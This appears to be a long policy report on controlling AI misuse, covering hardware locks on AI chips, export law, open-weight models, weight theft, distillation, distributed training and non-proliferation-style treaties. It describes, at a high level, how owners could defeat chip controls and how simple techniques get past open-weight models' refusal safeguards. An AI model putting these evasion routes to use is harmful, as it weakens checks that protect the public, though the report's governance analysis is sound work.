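The ordinary, key-based version of the check would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The higher annual figure is about the price of 400 H100s.

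### Permits that expire

A location check can show that a chip has moved, but it cannot stop anyone from using the chip. A renewable operating licence could do so by allowing the chip to do only a certain amount of work. The issuer signs this digital permit, and the chip checks the signature, counts its own work, and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out.

Each permit carries the chip's identity number, so it will not work on another chip. It also carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any permit older than the last one it used. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. An owner could still defeat the system by tampering with the part that counts the work or the part that stops the chip.

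Farm machinery provides a precedent. In 2022, Russian troops took almost $5 million worth of machines from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. When some of the equipment reached Chechnya, the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely.

The length of a permit strongly affects how much misuse stolen chips allow. Suppose a group steals sixteen H100s with fresh permits, each good for three months of work at 40 per cent utilisation. The chips can perform about 4.9 × 10²² FLOP, enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens more than 1,100 times. Permits for one day's work would allow about thirteen such jobs. But with daily permits, a failure of the issuer's servers could shut down honest users within a day.

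The minor states that buy these chips would care who holds the signing key. Suppose Kenya's hospitals use them to read X-rays and its banks use them to detect fraud. If the US government alone could sign permits, it could stop both uses by refusing renewals. It might never do so, but Kenyan negotiators would have to consider the possibility in any dispute with Washington. Giving Nvidia the key would help little, since Nvidia has to obey American law.

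Several parties could share the power to sign, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares to distributing a veto. If all five of five key holders had to sign, any one of them could shut down Kenya's hospitals by refusing. If any three signatures were enough, no holder could stop or authorise the chips alone.

Kenya could also ask for permits that last a year, which would give it time to find other chips if the issuer turned hostile. Permits that long would be very useful to a thief, so the issuer might reserve them for data centres that inspectors visit.

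### Limits on connections and uses

Since the chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, restricting their connections limits the size of the run. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the first, the manufacturer builds chips into a fixed group, or pod, with fast connections inside it and only slow ones to the outside. In the second, each chip checks the identity of every chip it connects to and blocks connections beyond a set number, which only an authorised body can raise.

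If pods were limited to 64 H100s, each could perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 125 years. Owners might get around the limit by tampering with a few chips and using them as bridges between pods, or by using training methods that need less communication. Even within the limit, 64 chips could run a model with a trillion weights, or train AlphaFold 2 in a day and a half. The limit would therefore do little to stop a terrorist group from using someone else's model. It would be more useful for trade with minor states, since exporters could sell network-limited chips to countries they would not trust with ordinary ones.

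A locked operating mode restricts what each chip can do, however many chips a group has. One version lets a chip run models but not train them efficiently. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate this idea as moderately ready, meaning it still needs significant work. Such a mode would hinder fine-tuning, but a group could still run a model that someone else had already stripped of its safeguards.

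A chip could instead run only approved models. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only particular chips could unlock them, and those chips would run the model only with its safeguards in place. This suits minor states much better. A Kenyan ministry could use a leading model privately on its own premises, and a thief who copied the encrypted files could not run them. But the chips would also have to block every other model, or the thief could use an open-weight one instead.

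Nvidia has already sold chips with a locked mode. In 2021 it limited how fast some graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model. By May 2022, a mining company had published a program that removed it from nearly all the others.

### Sealing the chip

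All of these controls depend on preventing the owner from accessing the keys and counters. The most ambitious proposal for doing so, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would put the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which could read all the data going in and out.

The guarantee processor could confirm facts such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train" without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to let the AI chip run unless its owner installed an update every three months. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger erasure of the keys and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

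The enclosure must let a powerful chip's heat escape, avoid false alarms that would destroy expensive equipment, and withstand tampering by government laboratories. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that buyers might accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances and 5 per cent if the law required it. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. That looks optimistic, since in 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled controls their lowest readiness rating.

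A simpler enclosure could show signs of tampering without disabling anything. This would work for inspecting a company that wants to keep buying chips, but it would not stop a group that is never inspected, such as a cult.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

The location check is the closest to wide use. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has put a similar check into Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips in data centres. The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

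According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia's location-tracking software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses reply times and other server data to judge whether they are at authorised sites. Those chips are about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025. Attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*.

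The customer installs the software, so a smuggler can leave it out. Nvidia would then have to notice the missing chips and refuse to sell the customer more, which would deter only customers who want more.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require some way of verifying the location of advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By 9 December it was one of the three chip measures in the defence bill that Congress was on track to pass, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

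The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

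Trade associations also want proof that the technology works at a global scale before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can prove the technology works at that scale without deploying it.

The act's effect will depend on how the Commerce Department applies it. The draft that Newsroom America describes would accept inspections, companies' own statements or electronic location checks. A smuggler who can forge a customer's papers can also forge a statement about where its chips are, so inspections and electronic checks would be much more useful.

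### How long the old chips stay useful

Chips already sold lack most of these controls. Some could get a location check through a firmware update, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to build new security hardware into all the leading chips. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. If designers started now, chips with the new hardware would replace the old ones at the frontier between mid-2030 and late 2034.

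How long the old chips keep working matters more for misuse. The computing centre in Avellar and Grunewald's example replaced about 0.45 per cent of its chips a year. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, chip and memory faults occurred at a rate equivalent to about 9 per cent of its chips a year, though not every fault destroyed a chip.

| Chips lost each year | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years |
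|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 98% | 96% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% |

Even at the highest failure rate, half of the chips sold in 2026 would still work in 2033, but they would make up a tiny share of the world's computing power. If total capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use today will account for about 6 per cent of it in three years and less than 1 per cent in five. Their small share is reassuring about frontier training, but millions of unlocked chips would remain, and better methods would let each of them do more.

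### Which buyers the locks would stop

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who spend little on breaking a control and fear discovery, owners who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and owners who do not care whether anyone finds out. A Malaysian cloud company that depends on Nvidia probably belongs in the first group, and a state that buys through front companies in the second. A location check may be enough to deter both. North Korea and most terrorist groups would not care about discovery once they had the chips, so only a control that stops the chip from running would work on them.

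A terrorist group would find a good hardware lock hard to break because it would need specialists, instruments and spare chips to ruin while learning. A capable state has all of these. If breaking the lock cost $10,000 a chip, a state could unlock 1,000 chips for $10 million, less than it would pay for the chips themselves.

A group's lack of skill protects others only while each chip has to be unlocked separately. If someone publishes a program that removes the lock, as happened with the limit on cryptocurrency mining, unskilled groups can use it too. A state or a criminal business could also sell already unlocked chips. Designers who want to stop terrorist groups should therefore prioritize preventing attacks that need only software, even if a government laboratory could still open the chip.

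### Backdoors, remote shutdown and lost sales

In August 2025, China accused Nvidia of putting backdoors, or hidden means of access, into its chips. Nvidia denied it. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too.

This objection applies much more strongly to permits than to location checks. A chip that signs a random number reveals roughly where it is, but the server gains no control over the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that Nvidia's program only observes and cannot switch off a smuggled chip. Customers can also inspect the program's code.

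A renewable permit acts as a kill switch, because the issuer can disable a chip by not renewing its permit. An attacker could also disable chips by taking the permit servers offline, and one who stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. Longer permits and shared keys reduce these risks but do not eliminate them. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design of their guarantee processor so that buyers can look for backdoors, and keeping the tamper response separate from the processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

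Chip companies also fear that foreign customers will buy from a rival whose chips have no such controls. The risk is real, especially if Huawei can supply enough chips. But without such controls, governments may refuse to allow the sale. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling to countries that might otherwise face new export controls because of smuggling. A Malaysian company that now needs a licence for every purchase might gladly accept a location check in exchange for faster approval, but it would have much less reason to accept a chip that the US government could turn off.

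## Routes to dangerous capabilities that need few chips

Licences, customer checks and hardware locks work by making AI chips harder to obtain or use, so they do little against someone who needs only a few chips, or none. The five main ways around them each call for a different kind of control.

| Route | Computing power the actor needs | Control that applies instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | one to five servers to run a copy | the developer's choices before release |
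| Stolen weights | the same | the developer's security |
| Distillation | from a few chip-hours upwards | the provider's watch over its accounts |
| Training over many small sites | slightly more than ordinary training | inspection of the sites |
| Ordinary account | none | safeguards and identity checks |

Training over many sites doesn't save any chips. It only makes them harder to find.

### How far open-weight models lag

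The easiest route is to download a model. How dangerous this route is depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. It was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so it has not been shrinking steadily.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
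| General capability, Epoch AI's index | 4 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
| Hacking, British government tests, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI's index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The second and third rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests. The private tests are probably more reliable, because a developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

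The figures for hacking come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based the Epoch AI estimate on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

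A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In a British and American study in July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 per cent overall on hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot published the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that this version performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June.

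On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Neither model broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, though two OpenAI models have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

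Running such a model takes more than a gaming PC. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it needs at least 35 H100s, which means using five eight-GPU servers. Renting all five costs $80 an hour. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from Z.ai, has 320 billion weights and fits on one server.

### What happens to safeguards after release

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, filter dangerous requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these options. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo it.

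In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks but complied after repeated attempts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. However, CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also found gaps in the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, which allowed help with developing attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

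Developers can also try to leave the dangerous ability out. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) before publishing the weights. AISI's results indicate that the model still had substantial hacking ability.

Filtering the training data may work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked this knowledge after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. This is the most encouraging result on safeguards that survive release, but the test used little compute. At six operations per weight per token, the fine-tuning takes one H100 about nine hours, and a state could do thousands of times more. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information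 supplied in the prompt.

Nobody can recall published weights, so any control has to come before release. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so those companies and the Chinese government decide whether to release the weights, and American law has little influence over that decision.

### Stolen weights

A thief can copy a closed model quickly. A trillion weights at one byte each take a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take nine days, giving the company longer to notice it.

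The research organisation RAND set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024). Each level is meant to stop a particular class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | crime syndicates, rich terrorist groups, disloyal employees | $1 million |
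| 4 | routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | those agencies' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence between superpowers that depends on each side being able to observe the other's projects, while rogue actors must be kept from the model weights altogether. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that security therefore has to be strong enough to stop non-state groups but weak enough for rival countries to spy on and sabotage the project.

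That target seems to lie around level 3. But North Korea is a rogue actor in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense, and the hackers behind its cryptocurrency thefts may well be able to get past level 3. Security that stops North Korea would also make spying harder for China. A superpower that can spy on a project may also be able to copy the weights, which would leave two sets to protect.

If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to ten months, stealing weights also gains a thief only that much time. A terrorist group has little reason to spend $1 million and risk discovery to steal a model when it could download a comparable one within a year. Weight security would matter much more if the companies that now publish their best models stopped doing so.

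### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation can be very cheap. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, collected 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's models and fine-tuned an open 32-billion-weight model on them. The resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model at competition mathematics. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, which costs about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

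The open model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the thousand answers mainly trained it to reason for longer. Transferring a broad range of skills takes far more data. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account could have passed for an ordinary busy customer's.

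Chip controls have little effect on distillation, but the company whose model is being copied can make it harder. It can verify customers, limit how many questions they ask, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and hide the model's full reasoning. Safeguards that make the model refuse questions about pathogens also prevent another model from learning about them directly from its answers, although general skill in biology may still carry over.

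This makes distillation a better route for a state or a company than for a terrorist group, which could more easily download a model that someone else has distilled.

### Training over many small sites

A government that wanted to hide a large training run could divide it among many buildings, but communication between them would slow the training. The chips normally exchange corrections to the model's weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, each exchange would be 144 gigabytes and take 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second line. If each step took ten seconds to compute, the chips would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

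Google DeepMind's *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem. Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their results. In the example, the chips would work for 83 minutes between exchanges and be busy about 81 per cent of the time. Because the copies diverge between exchanges, the run needs somewhat more computing power to reach the same quality, and the extra amount tends to grow with the number of sites.

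The company Prime Intellect used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s in five countries. Covenant-72B, the largest such run when it finished in early 2026, trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A single cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform that much computation in two weeks.

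Memory limits how small the sites can be. With this method, each site has to hold a whole copy of the model plus the other data needed for training, about 16 bytes per weight in total. A 72-billion-weight model needs at least 15 H100s per site, and a trillion-weight model needs at least 200. Splitting one copy across sites would bring back the heavy traffic between them.

An embargoed state might accept these drawbacks to keep inspectors from finding its programme, but it would still have to acquire all the chips, so export controls apply as before. If it rented them, the November 2026 rule might count the sites together as "linked" data centres, though nobody has tested how BIS will apply that term. Small sites do create a new difficulty for treaties that rely on spotting large buildings, since a site with 200 H100s draws only about a quarter of a megawatt.

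### Ordinary accounts and vetted users

Account access to Claude or ChatGPT is the route that gives the provider the most control, because every request leaves a record. The provider can also change its rules quickly. On 8 December 2026, for example, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption.

Honest users need some of the dangerous abilities. A security engineer testing a bank's defences asks a model for much the same help as a thief would. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic therefore require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

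Staged release goes further by giving defenders access first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai took a similar approach on a smaller scale, giving chosen security partners access to GLM-5.3 and holding back the weights for two weeks. Two weeks is enough time to make some urgent repairs, but not for most customers to install them.

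The US government has begun to take part in these decisions. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which calls the result a licensing system in practice.

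Such an order takes effect within hours, whereas a ban on chip sales does not affect chips already sold. The order applies to friendly and hostile states alike. An Iranian spy would lose access to the tool, but so would Bolivian hospitals and Dutch banks that use it to find flaws in their own systems.

Attackers can turn to open models, which the voluntary framework does not cover so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. By late June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought that progress in open models had made it pointless to argue about who should have Mythos. That was premature, because Kimi K3.1 Pro did not match Mythos 5 until the autumn, and defenders could use the months in between.

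### "Big Compute" and "Proliferation"

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) contrasts two pictures of AI. In one, the "Big Compute" paradigm, dangerous capabilities come from enormous training runs that few companies can afford and that are hard to hide. Compute controls are based on this picture.

In the "Proliferation" paradigm, dangerous models are small, hidden from regulators, improved after training, trained on scattered computers, or openly published. Each of these makes the others worse. For example, a small model is easier to train on scattered computers, and a published one gives everyone a starting point for improvements. Kembery also describes a "slipstream effect", in which the largest models help researchers find better methods, which reduces the computing power everyone else needs.

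If Kembery is right, thresholds based on training compute will miss many dangerous models, and governments will have to protect algorithms, sensitive data, and the techniques that unlock a model's abilities. Governments can count chips without reading anyone's work, but to stop an algorithm from spreading they have to restrict what researchers publish, which is a much less comfortable task.

Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, making it one of the largest training runs. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index but took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a ninetieth as much. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could supply that much computing power in under six months. A minor state with the same chips would probably do worse, because Moonshot had skilled engineers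 and, if Anthropic's accusation is right, answers from Claude to learn from.

Both pictures are partly right. The company with the best model still needs a vast number of chips, as Big Compute predicts, but the way last year's abilities spread looks much more like Proliferation.

### Toner's case for adaptation

The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, draws this distinction by what a policy targets. A frontier target is whoever has the most powerful model at the time, while a fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that chip controls can work for a frontier target but won't work for long for a fixed-capability target, because a given ability keeps getting cheaper.

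A permanent ban on the spread of dangerous AI would become more intrusive and less effective each year. Toner compares it to controlling uranium if the amount needed for a bomb shrank every year. At first, inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that even nuclear non-proliferation, which has a real physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

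Toner therefore proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread or by forecasting a capability earlier. Toner supports modest delays, including the current practice of keeping the newest models closed, but objects to permanent denial as the goal.

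*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible preparations by when they take effect. Some prevent a harmful use, for example by making it illegal or screening orders for DNA. Others block the harm once somebody attempts it, as a spam filter does with a fraudulent email. The rest, such as backups that let a hospital reopen the day after an attack, limit the damage afterwards. The paper recommends that societies repeatedly identify risks, respond to them and check the results, because the threats will keep changing.

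### What a delay would have to achieve

Such preparation takes a long time. To patch software, for example, someone has to find each flaw, then write and distribute a fix, and the owner of every affected machine has to install it.

AI has made the first part much faster. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla repaired 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview. It had repaired about 420 in the previous 14 months. If Firefox contained 2,000 flaws that an AI model could find, Mozilla would need more than five years to repair them at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

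It got roughly five months. By late September, Fasano and colleagues were describing GLM-5.3 as having strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview.

Installing the repairs is slower. The table assumes that a fixed share of the remaining unrepaired machines gets the repair in each period. The rates are illustrative.

| Machines | Assumed rate | Still exposed after 5 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
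|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers that update themselves | half each week | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Company servers | half every two months | 18% | 2% | almost none |
| Home routers | half each year | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Industrial controllers that nobody can update | 5% replaced each year | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A one-year delay would do a lot to protect company servers but very little to protect waterworks. To protect waterworks, engineers would have to disconnect the old controllers from the internet or put a newer, repairable device in front of them. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If each team could secure two a week, the job would take 250 teams two years, 500 teams one year, or 1,200 teams five months. This is expensive but possible, provided somebody hires and trains the teams before the delay begins. A minor state has fewer waterworks,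 but may also have few people who can do the work.

Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the repair. Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could exploit this "patch gap". The model built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs and 8 of 21 repairs to the core of Windows.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this too, in the $1,000 Firefox attacks. If a user just loaded a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. The same method failed against Google's Chrome. Each published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw, so when defenders find and fix hundreds of flaws a month, installing fixes slowly becomes more dangerous than before.

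### Where adaptation may fall short

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, because several new threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. A critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web says hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

The autumn of 2026 was an early test of the cyber risk from open models. After a wave of critical flaws that some called "Black October", Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and advocate of open models, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He cites reports that emergency security teams were under strain, but takes this as a sign that the system was working. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach.

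Biology is a harder case, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defence because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. The fastest vaccine so far, against Covid-19, received its first major authorisation about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Developers cannot start work on a vaccine for a specific pathogen before that pathogen exists. Governments can use the time to stockpile masks, build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, all of which Toner suggests in some form. These measures would reduce deaths but might not prevent a pandemic.

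Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary. That seems right for biology, and it does not really contradict Toner, who favours delay where feasible. The disagreement is about how long a restriction can last and how much freedom is worth giving up to extend it.

### What running many copies still takes

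Someone with free weights still needs chips to run them, and the number of chips determines how much they can do at once. One of Kimi's successful attacks cost $42, which would pay for 21 hours on an H100 at $2 per chip-hour. Attacking 10,000 similar networks would then take about 210,000 chip-hours. A gang with 1,000 H100s would need nine days. A gang with five servers, just enough to hold one copy of the model, would need seven months, and defenders would probably notice the pattern and respond well before the end.

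Cheaper models weaken this limit. AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 but only $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang that can make do with the cheaper model gets nearly forty times as many attempts for the same money.

The limit is much firmer for large projects. A government that wanted a million AI agents to run its economy, weapons research and cyberattacks would need about 50,000 H100s, at the twenty agents per chip assumed earlier. These would cost $1.5 billion and draw more than 60 megawatts, about as much as the largest data centre in Russia. An embargoed state would struggle to smuggle in or hide that many chips. It could instead use a foreign company's chips through ordinary accounts, but the company would probably notice one customer running a million agents.

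## Agreements that give small states a reason to comply

Chip licences, cloud checks and location software work better with help from the countries where the chips end up. The United States, for example, has to rely on Malaysian customs officers to open containers in Port Klang. But Malaysia gains little from helping. Strict inspections would drive some of its data-centre business to less careful neighbours, and its hospitals and banks would still depend on chips and models that Washington could withhold. A government in this position may ignore smuggling, buy from Huawei, or help a state under embargo. Several researchers have therefore designed agreements that would reward small states for restraint.

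### The nuclear bargain

Most of these designs borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody is diverting nuclear material from their power stations and laboratories to weapons. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology and to assistance with it. The treaty also commits all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

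The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has held better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, and the treaty has 191 parties. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991. But the treaty is only part of the reason. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that the major powers also gave security guarantees to states that complied and threatened those that did not. Japan and West Germany could do without a bomb partly because the United States protected them.

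India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear bombs. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with India anyway, so it received much of the treaty's reward while keeping its weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 but produced plutonium that it did not fully declare. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, but the other side never finished the reactors, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

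Disarmament is the least fulfilled promise of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000, but none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states has given up its arsenal. The other members have complained about this for decades, but nearly all have stayed. They seem to value civilian nuclear technology, and the knowledge that their neighbours have no bomb, more than the promise of disarmament.

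### Why a state would cheat

States would face familiar temptations under agreements on AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention free-riding, in which a state benefits from other states' safety efforts without contributing. A state might also cheat, for instance by training a larger model than the agreement allows, or cut corners on safeguards to work faster.

Chip smuggling makes a simple example. Suppose a government could let 10,000 chips go to an embargoed buyer and earn $25,000 on each, roughly the black-market premium in one of the Chinese cases. It would gain $250 million. If the supplier caught it, the country would lose five years of access to AI chips and models. A government that cares only about money complies if

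q × k × V > $250 million

where q is the chance of being caught, k is the chance that the supplier would otherwise have kept its promise of access, and V is the value of five years' access.

| Value of access per year | k | q | Expected loss from cheating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 100% | 20% | $400 million | comply |
| $100 million | 100% | 20% | $100 million | cheat |
| $400 million | 50% | 20% | $200 million | cheat |
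| $400 million | 50% | 40% | $400 million | comply |

An unreliable supplier weakens the incentive to comply, just as a stingy one does. If a government thinks Washington may cut it off whatever it does, it has less to lose by cheating, and inspectors have to catch twice as many cheats to compensate.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states have less reason to cheat on a non-proliferation agreement than on an arms control agreement between great powers, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. This is less reassuring about misuse, since a terrorist group can get chips from the tenth careless country as easily as from the first.

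The leading powers may also undermine their own agreement. Their companies want to sell to the excluded states, and their diplomats want to make exceptions for friends, as they did for India. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the pressure to relax controls grows as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the committee that had coordinated Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc.

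### Four designs

The main proposals differ most in who has to act first.

| Design | Who starts it | What it limits | Who inspects | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | the United States and allied chip-producing countries | imports of large numbers of leading chips | an international AI agency | no more leading chips until it complies |
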